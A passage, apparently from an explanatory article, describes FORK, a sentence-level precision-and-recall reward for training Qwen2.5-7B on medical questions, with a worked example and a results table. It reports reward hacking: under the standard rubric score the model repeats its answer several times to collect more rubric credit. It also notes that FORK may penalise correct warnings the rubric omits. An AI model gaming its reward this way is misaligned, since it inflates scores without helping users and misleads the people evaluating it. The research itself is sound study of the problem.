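Their own reward, FORK, scores every sentence. An AI grader decides whether each sentence is factually correct and whether it helps to meet the rubric. Several sentences that serve the same criterion share its credit, so repetition doesn't pay. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall $R$ is the usual rubric score. The reward is their harmonic mean:

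$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an answer earns 80% of the rubric's points in 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.4, and its reward, the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, is 0.53. If the model removes 10 of the other 12 sentences, precision doubles and the reward rises to 0.80. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so high coverage makes up for low precision much less than it would in a plain average.

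Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against the original | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoidance | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
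| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The model trained on the standard score learned to repeat itself. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then answered again in more detail, and did this several times. FORK stopped the repetition and kept about three quarters of the gain in recall. A version with more weight on recall kept the full gain, with a precision of 49.0.

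The win rate probably overstates FORK's advantage, because the judge had the same instructions as Scale AI's panel, and those instructions reward much of what FORK trains for. But FORK still won 85% of comparisons when the judge used instructions from a different study. Its safety rating was 6.06, compared with 5.46 for the original model and 4.98 for the standard reward, although FORK doesn't target safety directly. Factual correctness, at 4.81, only recovered to about the original model's 4.90.

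FORK still relies on the rubric to decide which sentences are necessary. If the rubric for the ibuprofen question doesn't mention ulcers, a correct warning about them counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward, as with OpenAI's length adjustment. FORK would therefore train the model to leave the warning out, whereas the standard rubric score would ignore it.
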